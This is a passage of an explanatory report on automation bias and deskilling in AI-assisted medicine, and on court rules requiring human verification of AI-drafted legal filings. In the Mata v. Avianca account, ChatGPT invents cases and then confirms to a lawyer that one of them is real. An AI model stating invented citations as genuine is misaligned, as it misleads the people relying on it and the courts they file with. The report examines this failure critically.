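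Another experiment from 2023 measured automation bias among forty clinicians, who looked for a torn anterior cruciate ligament, a common knee injury, on MRI scans from 200 cases, once with AI and once without. Because each clinician worked both ways, the researchers could see where the AI had corrected a mistake and where it had caused one. The clinicians did better with AI, but the researchers attributed 45.5% of the remaining mistakes to automation bias, which affected clinicians at every level of expertise. This figure can't be compared directly with Dratsch and colleagues' results because it is a share of the remaining mistakes, not the share of wrong suggestions that clinicians followed. A hospital that looked only at total accuracy would see an improvement and could miss that the tool was causing nearly half of the remaining errors.

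Later studies suggest that experience protects people from AI errors better than these two experiments implied. In the 2025 experiment *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine radiologists read 20 brain scans with and without AI. On some scans, the AI had marked an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery) that was not there. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 63.3% of readings without AI and 23.3% with it. The share fell from 60.0% to 46.7% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3% among the very experienced. Each figure is based on only 30 readings.

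*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation published in October 2026, found a similar divide among trainee radiologists. Misleading risk estimates nearly halved the accuracy of early-stage trainees on malignant cases, while accuracy stayed about the same among trainees who had completed a breast imaging rotation. Even with correct advice, though, the early-stage trainees chose the right BI-RADS category in only 44.0% of malignant cases.

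Together these results suggest that inexperienced reviewers are the easiest to mislead and that experience helps, though not reliably. A law that requires "a licensed clinician" treats a newly qualified doctor and one with 20 years' practice alike, so a company that wants cheaper review has reason to hire the newly qualified doctor.

### When the AI overlooks something

A reviewer may also miss a problem because the software did not flag it. In an eye-tracking experiment, ten NHS breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Sánchez reports that the readers' median sensitivity for cancers the AI had missed fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* adds that the readers looked at these cancers less often and for less time.

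The experiment was small and deliberately included many AI errors. But it supports the concern about Germany's "normal" tag, because radiologists there also found fewer cancers in the tagged scans when they used the AI viewer. The proportional drop was about 45% in the experiment and 43% in the German programme. Both studies had few cancers, so the close match may be luck.

Some failures are invisible to any individual reviewer. Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone evaluated it independently. Sánchez recounts that when researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and about 88% of its alerts were false. A doctor sees one alert at a time and expects some false alarms. Even if a person approves each decision, someone still has to collect the results for thousands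 of patients to discover that seven out of eight alerts are false and that most real cases produce no alert.

### Wrong advice from language models

Language models write fluently, which may make their errors more persuasive. In one randomised trial, 44 doctors worked through six written cases and could choose to consult a language model's suggestions. Half received unmodified suggestions, and half received suggestions in which the researchers had inserted clinically significant errors for three of the cases. All 44 had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course, but Sánchez reports that the doctors who received the faulty suggestions reasoned less accurately.

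The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have reduced automation bias without eliminating it. The newsletter AI-Rx, which identifies the model as ChatGPT, therefore goes slightly further than the trial supports when it concludes that formal training does not prevent automation bias. Still, the result is evidence against a company relying on a training course as its only safeguard.

In another experiment that Sánchez describes, researchers gave doctors the same wrong advice and attributed it either to an AI or to a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. Professionals have always had to review colleagues' work, and they seem to have missed some errors before AI arrived. AI can spread an error more widely, since one faulty model can give the same wrong advice to every reviewer in a hospital chain.

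### Whether the pair does better than the AI alone

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish three increasingly demanding aims for human oversight: taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, and achieving better results together than either the person or the AI would alone. The third aim requires people to intervene when the AI is wrong and leave it alone when it is right.

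Goh and colleagues randomly assigned 50 doctors to diagnose complex written cases using either ordinary reference sources alone or those sources plus GPT-4, a model that is now several generations old. Sánchez gives the median scores as 74% without GPT-4 and 76% with it, an adjusted difference of 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

The doctors' score of 76% is about what they would have got by adopting the model's work in a random one in nine cases and keeping their own in the rest, though this is only a rough guide because the scores are medians. The researchers suggested that the doctors wrote poor prompts, stuck to their first ideas or dismissed correct suggestions, but did not test these explanations. The cases were written summaries, for which somebody had already gathered the relevant facts from the patient, so GPT-4's score of 92% is little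 evidence of how well it would have gathered those facts itself.

If an AI is more accurate than the person checking it, and that person can't tell when it is wrong, their overrides will usually make the results less accurate. Suppose an AI is right in 90 of 100 cases and a doctor in 80, and the doctor picks 20 cases at random to override. Of the 80 AI answers that stand, 72 are correct. The doctor gets 16 of the other 20 cases right, for a total of 88, two fewer than the AI alone.

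Now suppose the doctor can tell when an AI answer is likely to be wrong, and the 20 overrides include eight of the AI's ten errors. Of the 80 answers the doctor accepts, 78 are correct. If the doctor again gets 16 of the 20 overrides right, the total is 94. Assuming 16 is generous, because cases the AI gets wrong may be hard for people too. Still, the same doctor with the same number of overrides can make the results worse or better, depending only on which cases they choose.

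Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues found two mistakes that radiologists make in this choice. In their experiment, in which the chest X-ray tool CheXpert failed to improve radiologists' average results, the radiologists gave the tool's predictions too little weight compared with their own readings. They also treated the two as independent evidence, although both came partly from the same image. A shadow that looks like pneumonia to a radiologist may look like pneumonia to the software for the same reason, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone.

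These radiologists trusted the AI too little, while those in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment trusted it too much. The findings are compatible because neither group could reliably tell good advice from bad. A general instruction to be more or less sceptical would therefore reduce one kind of error but increase the other.

The broadest evidence is still the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues in *Nature Human Behaviour*, which found that humans working with AI performed worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. It pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and mid-2023, so it provides little direct evidence about current models. Humans with AI did outperform humans without it, which is often the comparison that matters to a hospital. Newer randomised evidence on diagnosis is scarce. Sánchez searched medical databases up to August 2026 and found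 only one randomised test of open-ended diagnosis that met the review's criteria, the trial by Goh and colleagues.

Doctors gain more from AI that shows them where to look. In a randomised trial of 685 colonoscopy patients, doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 54.8% of examinations with software that marked possible growths on the screen and 40.4% without it. Results in routine use are more modest. AGA's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* describes a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals, where detection rose by 4 percentage points at sites that adopted the software and fell slightly at the others. Zhou (2025) reports in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that doctors at Stanford found adenomas in 40.1% of examinations with a similar tool and 41.8% without it, and that the unit did not continue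 using it.

Sánchez suggests that the difference lies in how easily a doctor can check the output. A doctor can check a marked spot on the bowel wall by looking at it, but checking a diagnosis written in confident prose requires doing much of the diagnosing again. Nobody has tested this directly, but it fits the results so far, including those of Dratsch and colleagues, whose simulated AI supplied a grade for the whole scan. If Sánchez is right, human review should work worst for outputs such as a proposed coverage denial, where the reviewer can check the conclusion only by reading the whole record.

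### The Polish study of skill loss

Professionals who take over from a failed system need skills they may no longer practise. The most cited evidence that doctors lose such skills comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), a study of 19 doctors at four Polish centres who had each performed over 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks possible growths, and from then on they used it on some days but not others.

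The researchers compared examinations from the three months before AI was introduced with examinations from AI-free days in the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 examinations after the introduction to give doctors time to get used to the software. The adenoma detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

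A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of AI from the effects of other changes that winter. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The number of diagnostic colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients examined without AI were slightly younger, which would lower detection, but more of them were men, which would raise it. After adjusting for age group and sex, the researchers still found that the odds of detecting an adenoma were 31% lower for the later patients. But they did not know why 37% of the patients had been referred, and Zhou thinks some differences between the groups probably remained.

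Zhou also points out that the study did not record how long the doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, which is when they inspect the bowel. Doctors who hurry find less, so if these doctors were rushing to get through a waiting list, detection would have fallen with or without AI.

The examinations done *with* AI are another reason for doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, compared with 28.4% of examinations before the centres had any AI. Either the doctors were contributing so much less that the software could not make up for it, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. The second explanation seems at least as likely.

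The fall was also much larger among the female doctors. Detection fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women and from 25.2% to the same 22.4% among the 14 men, so the women account for about two-thirds of the total drop. It is hard to see why AI would affect women's skill five times as much as men's. Regression to the mean is a simpler explanation for at least some of the drop, because a group that has an unusually good three months, partly by chance, will tend to do worse in the next three. Budzyń and colleagues raise the same possibility for the centres that started with the highest rates.

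In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, also warned against concluding that AI alone was causing deskilling.

Even if AI did cause the fall, it may not have done so by deskilling the doctors. They had nearly 28 years' experience on average, and three months is a short time to lose skills built over that long. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was on. A lapse of attention harms patients just as much as lost skill would, but it should be easier to reverse.

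### Attempts to find the same effect elsewhere

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 13 doctors in Norway who performed 5,013 colonoscopies between November 2021 and June 2025. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. Before the study, seven had performed between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies and six had performed more. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or larger. This measure needs no laboratory test but depends on the doctor's estimate of size.

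| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced (adenomas) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group did significantly worse after the AI was removed. Among the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower than at the start, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% lower to 12% higher. The interval excludes a fall as large as the Polish one, although the two studies measured slightly different things.

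The results for the less experienced doctors are harder to interpret. Their last phase came on average about 17 months after their first, and they were presumably still learning, so ordinary improvement could have hidden some loss of skill. Three of the seven performed only 14 to 25 examinations each in the last phase. AI helped this group find more polyps, but they apparently did not learn to find more on their own. After the researchers adjusted for which doctor had performed each examination, the odds of finding a polyp without AI were almost the same as at the start.

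Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect in Poland was real but temporary. When the researchers measured the doctors' unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it.

A Japanese study makes that explanation less convincing. For *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) installed AI in half of one hospital's examination rooms and followed its doctors from 2021 to 2023. They analysed 4,712 colonoscopies, half with AI and half without, in patients matched by their characteristics. Adenoma detection without AI did not decline over the three years, even though AI remained in use in the other rooms. In the rooms without AI, doctors who started with high detection rates kept improving, and those with low rates did not change significantly. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura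 et al* (2026) gives the number of doctors as 53.

This study was not randomised either, and ordinary learning over three years could have masked a loss of skill. On balance, the evidence that AI quickly erodes experienced doctors' skills is weaker than the attention to the Polish result suggests. But the doctors in all three studies had learned to find polyps without AI, while the next generation may train with it from the beginning.

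### Evidence from law

The evidence on lawyers is much thinner. The better-known trials measure how quickly and how well people draft with AI, and provide less evidence on whether they notice its errors. In 2025 Schwarcz and colleagues published a randomised trial in which law students completed six legal tasks with OpenAI's o1-preview, with a legal research tool called Vincent AI, or with no AI. Both tools improved the quality of the work and saved time on most tasks. But o1-preview also introduced some hallucinations (invented facts or sources) into the students' submitted work. Students who used Vincent, which retrieves real legal material before it answers, produced about as many hallucinations as students without AI.

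The students could have checked o1-preview's output but did not catch every error. They were not practising lawyers and had no client or judge to answer to, so the trial is a poor guide to how often an experienced lawyer would miss a mistake in a document they had to sign.

Courts use risk scores to estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or commit another crime. In 2019 Green and Chen asked lay people to make such predictions with a score in front of them. The participants' predictions were less accurate than the score alone, and they could not judge well how accurate they or the score had been. They also responded to the score differently depending on the defendant's race, in ways that raised the predicted risk for Black defendants. Gaube and colleagues cite this research as evidence that human oversight can introduce errors and biases.

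A field trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, gave a different result. Eli Ben-Michael, Kosuke Imai and colleagues analysed cases in which a judge was randomly given or denied a risk score before deciding on bail. The score did not make the judge's decisions more accurate, and following it automatically would have made them worse, so requiring human judgement did not reduce accuracy here. These were simple scores, however, and one county's results don't transfer easily to a modern model.

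Researchers also have trouble establishing the right answer in experiments on legal work. A biopsy can show that a radiologist was wrong, but nobody can observe whether a defendant who stayed in jail would have returned to court if released, and two competent lawyers may disagree about whether a brief is persuasive. Invented citations are the main exception, since anyone can check whether the source exists.

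### Remedies that researchers have tested

Explaining the AI's advice is a popular remedy for missed errors, but it did little to help in two experiments. In a survey experiment at hospitals in 13 US states, researchers showed 572 clinicians nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. Some clinicians received advice from a systematically biased AI, with or without images showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the AI. The biased advice made the clinicians less accurate, and Miliard, in *JAMA research*, reports that the explanations did not meaningfully help. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions* reports a mammography experiment that tested both explanations and priming radiologists to feel positive or negative towards AI. Neither did much to stop the radiologists from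 following wrong suggestions.

One reason, according to Sánchez, is that many explanations are approximations that a second program computes after the AI has reached its answer, so they may not reflect how it got there. An explanation can look convincing without helping the reader tell a right answer from a wrong one.

In RSNA's *AI bias may impair accuracy*, Dratsch suggests showing the AI's uncertainty by displaying a probability for each output, and making users feel accountable for their decisions. The mammography experiment tested neither idea. The CheXpert experiment did give radiologists probabilities, and they still misjudged when to trust the tool.

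A stronger version is to hide the AI's answer when it is likely to mislead. The researchers in the knee experiment identified a range of AI outputs that tended to mislead clinicians, and estimated that withholding them would reduce automation bias by 41.7%. If that means 41.7% fewer errors from automation bias, it would prevent about 19 of every 100 mistakes made with AI, minus any new mistakes clinicians made because good advice was withheld too. The estimate came from existing data, and the clinicians never worked with the modified system. Vanderbilt University's *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions can improve human-artificial intelligence* (2026) uses a second model to decide which predictions to withhold, with particular attention to patient groups for whom the AI is less accurate.

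In the eye-tracking experiment, readers found fewer of the cancers that the AI had failed to flag, which suggests that a missing flag also influences people. A system that withholds an answer therefore has to tell the reader that it has done so.

Asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer has some experimental support, mostly from outside the professions. In 2021 Buçinca and colleagues tested this and other ways of making people think first on lay people choosing healthier ingredients for meals. These designs reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but people least liked the designs that reduced it most. Deciding first also takes longer, since the reviewer has to do the whole job before getting any help. PRAIM's safety-net alerts came after the radiologist's own reading, but the study did not compare them with alerts shown at the start, so nobody knows how much the order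 contributed to the results.

Researchers commonly plant errors in these experiments to measure how often people are misled. None of the experiments described here tested whether regularly planting errors in real work makes reviewers more alert. It might, or reviewers might just learn to recognise the planted errors.

The evidence on regular practice without AI is equally indirect. Okumura and colleagues' doctors used AI in some rooms but not others and kept their skills, which is encouraging. But the Polish doctors alternated by day, and their detection fell. To find out whether practice helps, researchers would have to randomly assign doctors to regular sessions without AI or to none, then test both groups unaided. They would need to include trainees, who have the most to lose.

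## Court filings and the duty to check what AI wrote

Since 2023, lawyers and people representing themselves have filed hundreds of documents citing cases that AI invented, even though looking up a case in a legal database takes about a minute. Courts hold whoever signs a filing responsible for its contents, and a growing number also require the signer to confirm that a human has checked what AI wrote. Most of these rules concern accuracy and leave open whether a lawyer still has to work out the argument.

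### How a language model invents a case

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting what text is likely to come next. Its training data includes many legal documents, in which a claim about the law usually comes with a citation in a fixed format: the names of two parties, the volume and page of a law report, a court and a year. If a lawyer asks for a case that supports an argument, the model can fill in each part of that format plausibly without looking anything up. The most likely text is usually the correct citation when the case is famous, because its details appear together many times in the training data. But there may be no case that supports an obscure point, and the model will still predict the most likely text and write a citation just as fluently.

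ChatGPT once invented a case, "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines, 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019)", using the names of a real airline, court and series of law reports. The volume and page belong to a decision by a different court. The Denver Gazette (2026) describes a similar error by a lawyer named Amarsingh, who asked ChatGPT for a case from the federal appeals court in Denver. ChatGPT returned a "10th Circuit sounding case name" and a supporting argument from the made-up case.

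Research tools that retrieve real cases before answering reduce the problem, but they can still misquote a decision or cite it for something the court never decided. A careful checker therefore has to confirm that each case exists, that the quotation is accurate and that the decision supports the argument. If looking up a case takes half a minute and reading it takes ten minutes, confirming that 30 cases exist takes 15 minutes and reading them all takes five hours.

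Better models make fewer errors, but a long brief has many places for one to occur. If 1% of citations are invented, each independently, the chance that a brief with 30 citations contains at least one invented citation is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. At 0.1%, the chance is about 3%, so a lawyer would check roughly 34 briefs for each one with an invented case, and many lawyers would decide before then that checking was a waste of time.

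### Why the signer answers for the filing

In US federal trial courts, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer, or a party without one, to sign every filing. By signing, they certify that, after a reasonable inquiry, the legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious case for changing it. In *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989), the Supreme Court treated this as a personal duty that the signer could not hand to a partner. Lawyers have long had this duty when signing work by junior colleagues and paralegals, and they have the same duty when signing work by AI. The federal court for the Eastern District of Texas has recognised that Rule 11 applies however a filing is prepared, according to Snell & Wilmer's *The Eastern District of Texas Announces Planned Amendment to AI-Related Local Rule*.

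The rule puts the duty on the signer, who can check the work and whom the court can punish. Judges have too many cases to research every citation from scratch, and the company that built the chatbot is not a party to the case. If the signer could blame the software for errors, the opponent would have to find them.

### Filings that nobody checked

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the case that made the problem famous, a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers for a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had invented. Many courts then began to consider special rules, according to LawNext's *In First for a U.S. Appeals Court* (2023).

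Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca over a knee injury from a serving cart. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, researched and wrote the brief with ChatGPT. Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed it. LoDuca should have checked the cases it cited, but he trusted Schwartz and read none of them. When Avianca's lawyers could not find the cases, the court asked for copies. Schwartz had asked ChatGPT whether one of them, *Varghese*, was real, and it had answered yes. The lawyers then filed the text of the supposed decisions, which ChatGPT had also written.

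Judge Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly, and made the lawyers write to their client and to the judges whose names appeared on the fake decisions. He faulted the lawyers for failing to check the AI's output and then standing by the decisions after the court had questioned them, but he saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool.

In June 2025 England's High Court considered two such failures together in *Ayinde v Haringey*. In the first, a junior barrister had cited five non-existent cases in a homeless man's claim against a London council. The barrister was responsible for checking the citations, and the law centre, which had instructed the barrister, was responsible for the whole case. When the council's lawyers asked about the citations, the law centre said the errors could easily be explained but did not explain them. The barrister denied using AI. The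 High Court concluded that the barrister had either used AI and lied about it or knowingly cited fake cases.

A judge had earlier ordered the barrister and the law centre to pay £2,000 each. The High Court referred the barrister and the responsible solicitor to their regulators. It also found grounds for contempt proceedings against the barrister, which can lead to prison, but decided not to start them, partly because the barrister was so inexperienced.

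In the second case, the client had done the legal research with AI and the solicitor had filed it without checking it. Of the 45 cases cited, 18 did not exist. The court also referred this solicitor to the regulator. It decided that guidance alone was not enough to prevent such failures, and called on the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical measures.

Butler Snow, a large US firm, already had such a measure. It had warned its lawyers about ChatGPT and required them to get approval before using it for legal research. While the firm was defending a former head of Alabama's prisons in *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), one of its lawyers ignored that policy and added citations from ChatGPT to a colleague's draft. Neither the colleague nor the senior lawyer in charge of the case checked them, although both their names were on the filings.

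Judge Anna Manasco reasoned that fines and embarrassment had evidently not deterred other lawyers. She publicly reprimanded the three lawyers, removed them from the case, referred them to the state bar, and ordered them to show her decision to their other clients and to the opposing lawyers and judges in those clients' cases. She did not sanction Butler Snow, because it had acted reasonably before and after the error. So the policy protected the firm, but it did not keep false citations out of court, because the filing process did not force anyone to follow it.

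In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), the plaintiff's lawyers left errors in a brief even after a warning. A lawyer at one firm had used AI to prepare an outline, and colleagues at a second firm turned it into a brief without knowing where the research came from. The special master, a lawyer appointed by the court to handle part of the case, told them he could not find two of the citations. According to *AI in the courts* (Ehrlich, 2025), an associate thanked him for catching cases "inadvertently included" and sent a revised brief that still contained errors. The special master found conduct "tantamount to bad faith" and ordered the firms to pay about $31,000.

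At least two people could have checked each of these filings, and seeing a second name on the document may have made both less careful. The heaviest penalties usually followed a later mistake, which was failing to look for a case after an opponent or a judge had said it could not be found. A lawyer who looks at that point can withdraw the citation the same day.

### From advice to requirement

The American Bar Association, the main national lawyers' organisation, advised in its Formal Opinion 512 in July 2024 that how much a lawyer needs to check AI output depends on the tool and the task. It also warned lawyers not to rely on AI alone for work that calls for professional judgement. The opinion is influential but not binding, because each state sets its own rules of conduct.

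Individual federal judges moved faster. Law360's *Judges' AI Orders Keep Trickling In As Fake Citations Persist* (2025) reported that Magistrate Judge José Arteaga in Pennsylvania required filers to identify which parts of a document AI had generated, name the tools and certify that they had checked every citation. In September 2025, the Tenth Circuit's bankruptcy appellate panel found that chatbots lacked the "guarantees of accuracy and reliability" that legal writing needs (*In re Use of Artificial Intelligence in Court Submissions* (2025)).

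Whole court systems followed in 2026. Florida's Supreme Court adopted a rule on AI hallucinations in May (LawNext's *Florida Supreme Court Tackles AI Hallucinations With New Rule*, 2026). In June, Connecticut's state judges began requiring people to independently verify AI-generated material and threatened to end the cases of anyone who doesn't (Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*). Pennsylvania is considering a similar rule (Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Pennsylvania may require lawyers, other court filers to verify AI-generated citations*, 2026).

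New York's lawyers' association has issued only advice. Its 96-page *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which its governing body approved on 31 October, has separate guidelines on verifying AI-assisted work, accuracy in court submissions, and the duties of firms and managers. One guideline covers "agentic" AI, which is authorized to act as well as draft.

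On 20 November the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit, which hears federal appeals from six western states, became the first federal appeals court to adopt a rule on AI in filings. The rule takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Fifth Circuit proposed one in 2023 but dropped it in 2024.

| Rule | Filings covered | What the filer must confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth Circuit draft, 2023 (dropped) | All | Either no generative AI was used, or a human reviewed and approved all its text, including legal analysis |
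| One federal judge in Colorado, December 2025 | All | Whether AI was used; that the filer "or another human" reviewed its text; that the cases are real |
| Florida, May 2026 | All | The authorities exist and the citations are accurate |
| Connecticut, June 2026 | Those with AI-generated material | The filer independently verified the citations, authorities and evidence |
| Tenth Circuit, January 2027 | Those prepared with AI | A human verified that the authorities exist, that quotations are accurate and that the decisions support the arguments |

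The Colorado wording comes from the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Standing Order Regarding AI Certification* (2025), which lets someone other than the signer do the checking. Reason's *AI-Generated Briefing Must Be Cite-Checked by Lawyer, Not Just a Paralegal* (2026) reports a stricter view. That view is easier to justify for deciding whether a case supports the argument, which usually requires legal training, than for confirming that the case exists, which a paralegal or a search program can do as well as a lawyer.

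Florida's requirement, as LawNext quotes it, does not mention AI. A lawyer who copies a fake case from a colleague's old brief also breaks it, and nobody has to establish what software the lawyer used. Arizona's law on insurance denials has the same advantage. Rules that single out AI are harder to write because they have to define it. According to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, the federal judiciary's efforts to write national AI rules have stalled partly over that definition.

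### What the Tenth Circuit requires

The Tenth Circuit allows lawyers to draft with AI. According to *Суд США утвердил правила использования ИИ в судебных документах* (2026), by the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ, filers must certify that a human checked the document before filing. They must also follow the court's procedural and ethical rules, support factual claims with the record, and not file to cause delay or run up costs.

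The court can act on its own initiative or at the opponent's request. It may refuse to consider the affected argument, strike the document, dismiss the appeal or uphold the decision under appeal. It may also impose fines, make the filer pay the opponent's legal fees, and start disciplinary proceedings that could end a lawyer's right to practise before it.

These penalties can fall on the lawyer who signed, the client or both. The client may therefore lose a sound argument because the lawyer did not look up a case, although few clients can supervise their lawyer's research. Fining the lawyer would punish the person at fault more precisely.

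The rule requires less than the phrase "mandatory human review" suggests. A lawyer could ask a model for an argument, confirm that each case exists and supports it, and sign truthfully without considering whether a different argument would serve the client better. For example, an AI-drafted brief might use real cases and accurate quotations to show that a landlord's neglect entitled a tenant to end the lease. That brief would be wrong for a tenant who wants repairs and hopes to stay in the flat.

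The September draft of the rule also covered legal analysis, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA in *У США юристів можуть зобов’язати перевіряти всі судові документи* (2026). Even this draft only required a human to check that the analysis was reliable, not to choose the argument. The American Bar Association's non-binding opinion came closer to protecting that choice than the binding rules that followed it.

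A court would struggle to enforce a duty to think. It can look up a citation, but it cannot tell from a competent brief who came up with the arguments. Lawyers borrowed arguments from treatises, colleagues and old briefs long before AI, and nobody proposed to stop them. The main way a judge can test whether a lawyer understands an argument is to ask about it.

### Judge Rosenstengel's order

Judge Nancy Rosenstengel of the federal court for the Southern District of Illinois held a hearing on 12 November 2026 in a disability case against U.S. Steel. Whenever she asked the plaintiff's lawyer, Tom Applewhite, a question, he typed on his phone, waited and read out the answer. Some of these pauses lasted 20 to 30 seconds, according to Radar Digital's *US judge bans AI in hearings and warns chatbots* (2026).

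Applewhite first said he was writing notes into a "system" that "pulls up my record for me". When Rosenstengel asked whether he was using AI, he admitted it. She told him to argue the case himself, but he kept using it. Wilkins (2026) recounts the exchange in *Lawyer Caught Reading AI Answers Off His Phone*, drawing on Rosenstengel's order of 30 November.

She did not sanction him, but she changed her courtroom guidelines to state what the court "previously thought went without saying": neither lawyers nor people representing themselves may use AI while presenting an argument or during a trial. They may still use it to prepare filings. *Federal judge says no to lawyers using chatbots in courtroom* (Davis, 2026) reports that Applewhite told Reuters he had used AI responsibly.

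The need for accuracy could justify the ban on its own, since nobody can find and read a case in 20 seconds. But Rosenstengel also objected that Applewhite had "offloaded core legal tasks to AI". She saw no sign that he had considered whether the answers were accurate, "much less whether the particular arguments served his client's interests".

Suppose a judge in a disability case asks whether the employee could have worked full shifts in March. The medical record shows that the employee could not, and a chatbot with access to it would correctly answer no. But that answer might concede that the employee could not do the job at all, which could defeat the claim. A lawyer who knew the case would add that the employee could have managed with a later start, which the company had refused. The Tenth Circuit's certificate would not catch this mistake, because the chatbot's answer is true.

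The ban does not stop a lawyer from asking AI the night before argument for answers to 50 likely questions and memorising them, although that lawyer would at least have had time to consider them. Rosenstengel distinguished Applewhite's conduct from using AI "merely to expedite his search through the record", but a lawyer who used it during argument only to find page 412 of a deposition would also break her rule. An exception for searching the record would be reasonable, though a judge watching a lawyer type on a phone may not be able to tell whether the lawyer is only searching.

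Rosenstengel also addressed a footnote to AI agents themselves, asking that when a user seems to want legal analysis during a hearing, they warn the user that courts generally disapprove and suggest checking the local rules. Courts cannot sanction a chatbot for failing to give these warnings, so the request depends on developers' willingness to build them into their products.

### Fewer reported cases in 2026

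Damien Charlotin, a French legal researcher and data consultant, keeps a public database of court decisions worldwide that deal with AI-invented material. It had passed 500 cases by November 2025. *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* (Henderson, 2026) reports that such cases have decreased in 2026, which Charlotin attributes to greater awareness of the problem and better models.

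Both explanations are plausible. Because more lawyers use AI each year, a falling number of cases would mean the rate per AI-assisted filing has fallen even faster. But the database can include only errors that somebody noticed and a court wrote about. Judges may now mention a fake citation only briefly, or not at all. Models that invent fewer cases may still misdescribe real ones, and an opponent has to read the decision to notice that.

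If lawyers are checking more carefully, they should be catching misdescribed cases as well as invented ones. If the models have simply improved, lawyers may be checking less, and the remaining errors will be more likely to get through. Researchers could test these explanations by reading the authorities cited in a random sample of briefs, including briefs nobody has challenged.

Verification rules also do little to limit the number of filings. Wilkins reports that in September a three-judge Florida panel warned that AI was producing a "flood of filings that are difficult to navigate". A 60-page brief with accurate citations would satisfy all the rules in the table, but someone would still have to read it.

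### Whether special rules are needed

Many lawyers consider these rules unnecessary. A commentary in Texas Lawbook called the Fifth Circuit's draft "largely redundant of existing rules" and warned that it could lead to satellite litigation, meaning side disputes that have little to do with the case. For example, an opponent might demand to know which sentences a chatbot wrote, or whether a spelling tool counts as generative AI. The Fifth Circuit dropped the proposal after such objections.

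The sanctions so far support the claim that courts already have enough power. Judges Castel and Manasco did not need an AI rule to impose them. The Tenth Circuit did not need one either in February 2026, when it ordered Amarsingh to pay $1,000 towards Frontier's legal expenses and notified the lawyer's regulators in Maryland. The panel said attorneys have a "fundamental duty to the court" to confirm that the cases they cite exist.

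The Tenth Circuit's clerk, Chris Wolpert, accepted that lawyers already had to check their filings, but told Reuters that the court kept seeing AI-assisted documents that lawyers had not checked. A certificate that the filing has been checked might help by reminding lawyers just before they file, when they can still correct the document. It also makes excuses harder, since anyone who certifies a check that never happened has made a false statement to the court. But lawyers sign many routine certificates, and a busy lawyer may sign this one without reading it.

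Nobody has shown that certificates reduce invented citations. Researchers could test this by comparing the rate of invented citations in the Tenth Circuit before and after its rule starts on 1 January 2027 with the rate in appeals courts that have no such rule. Reported cases were already falling, so a further fall in the Tenth Circuit would prove little without that comparison.

The burden on people without lawyers is a more serious objection. Rule 11 already applies to them, but many have never heard of it, so a plain instruction to check every case may help them more than it helps lawyers. They can use free websites to find out whether a case exists, but the Tenth Circuit also requires them to certify that it supports their argument, which is much harder to judge.

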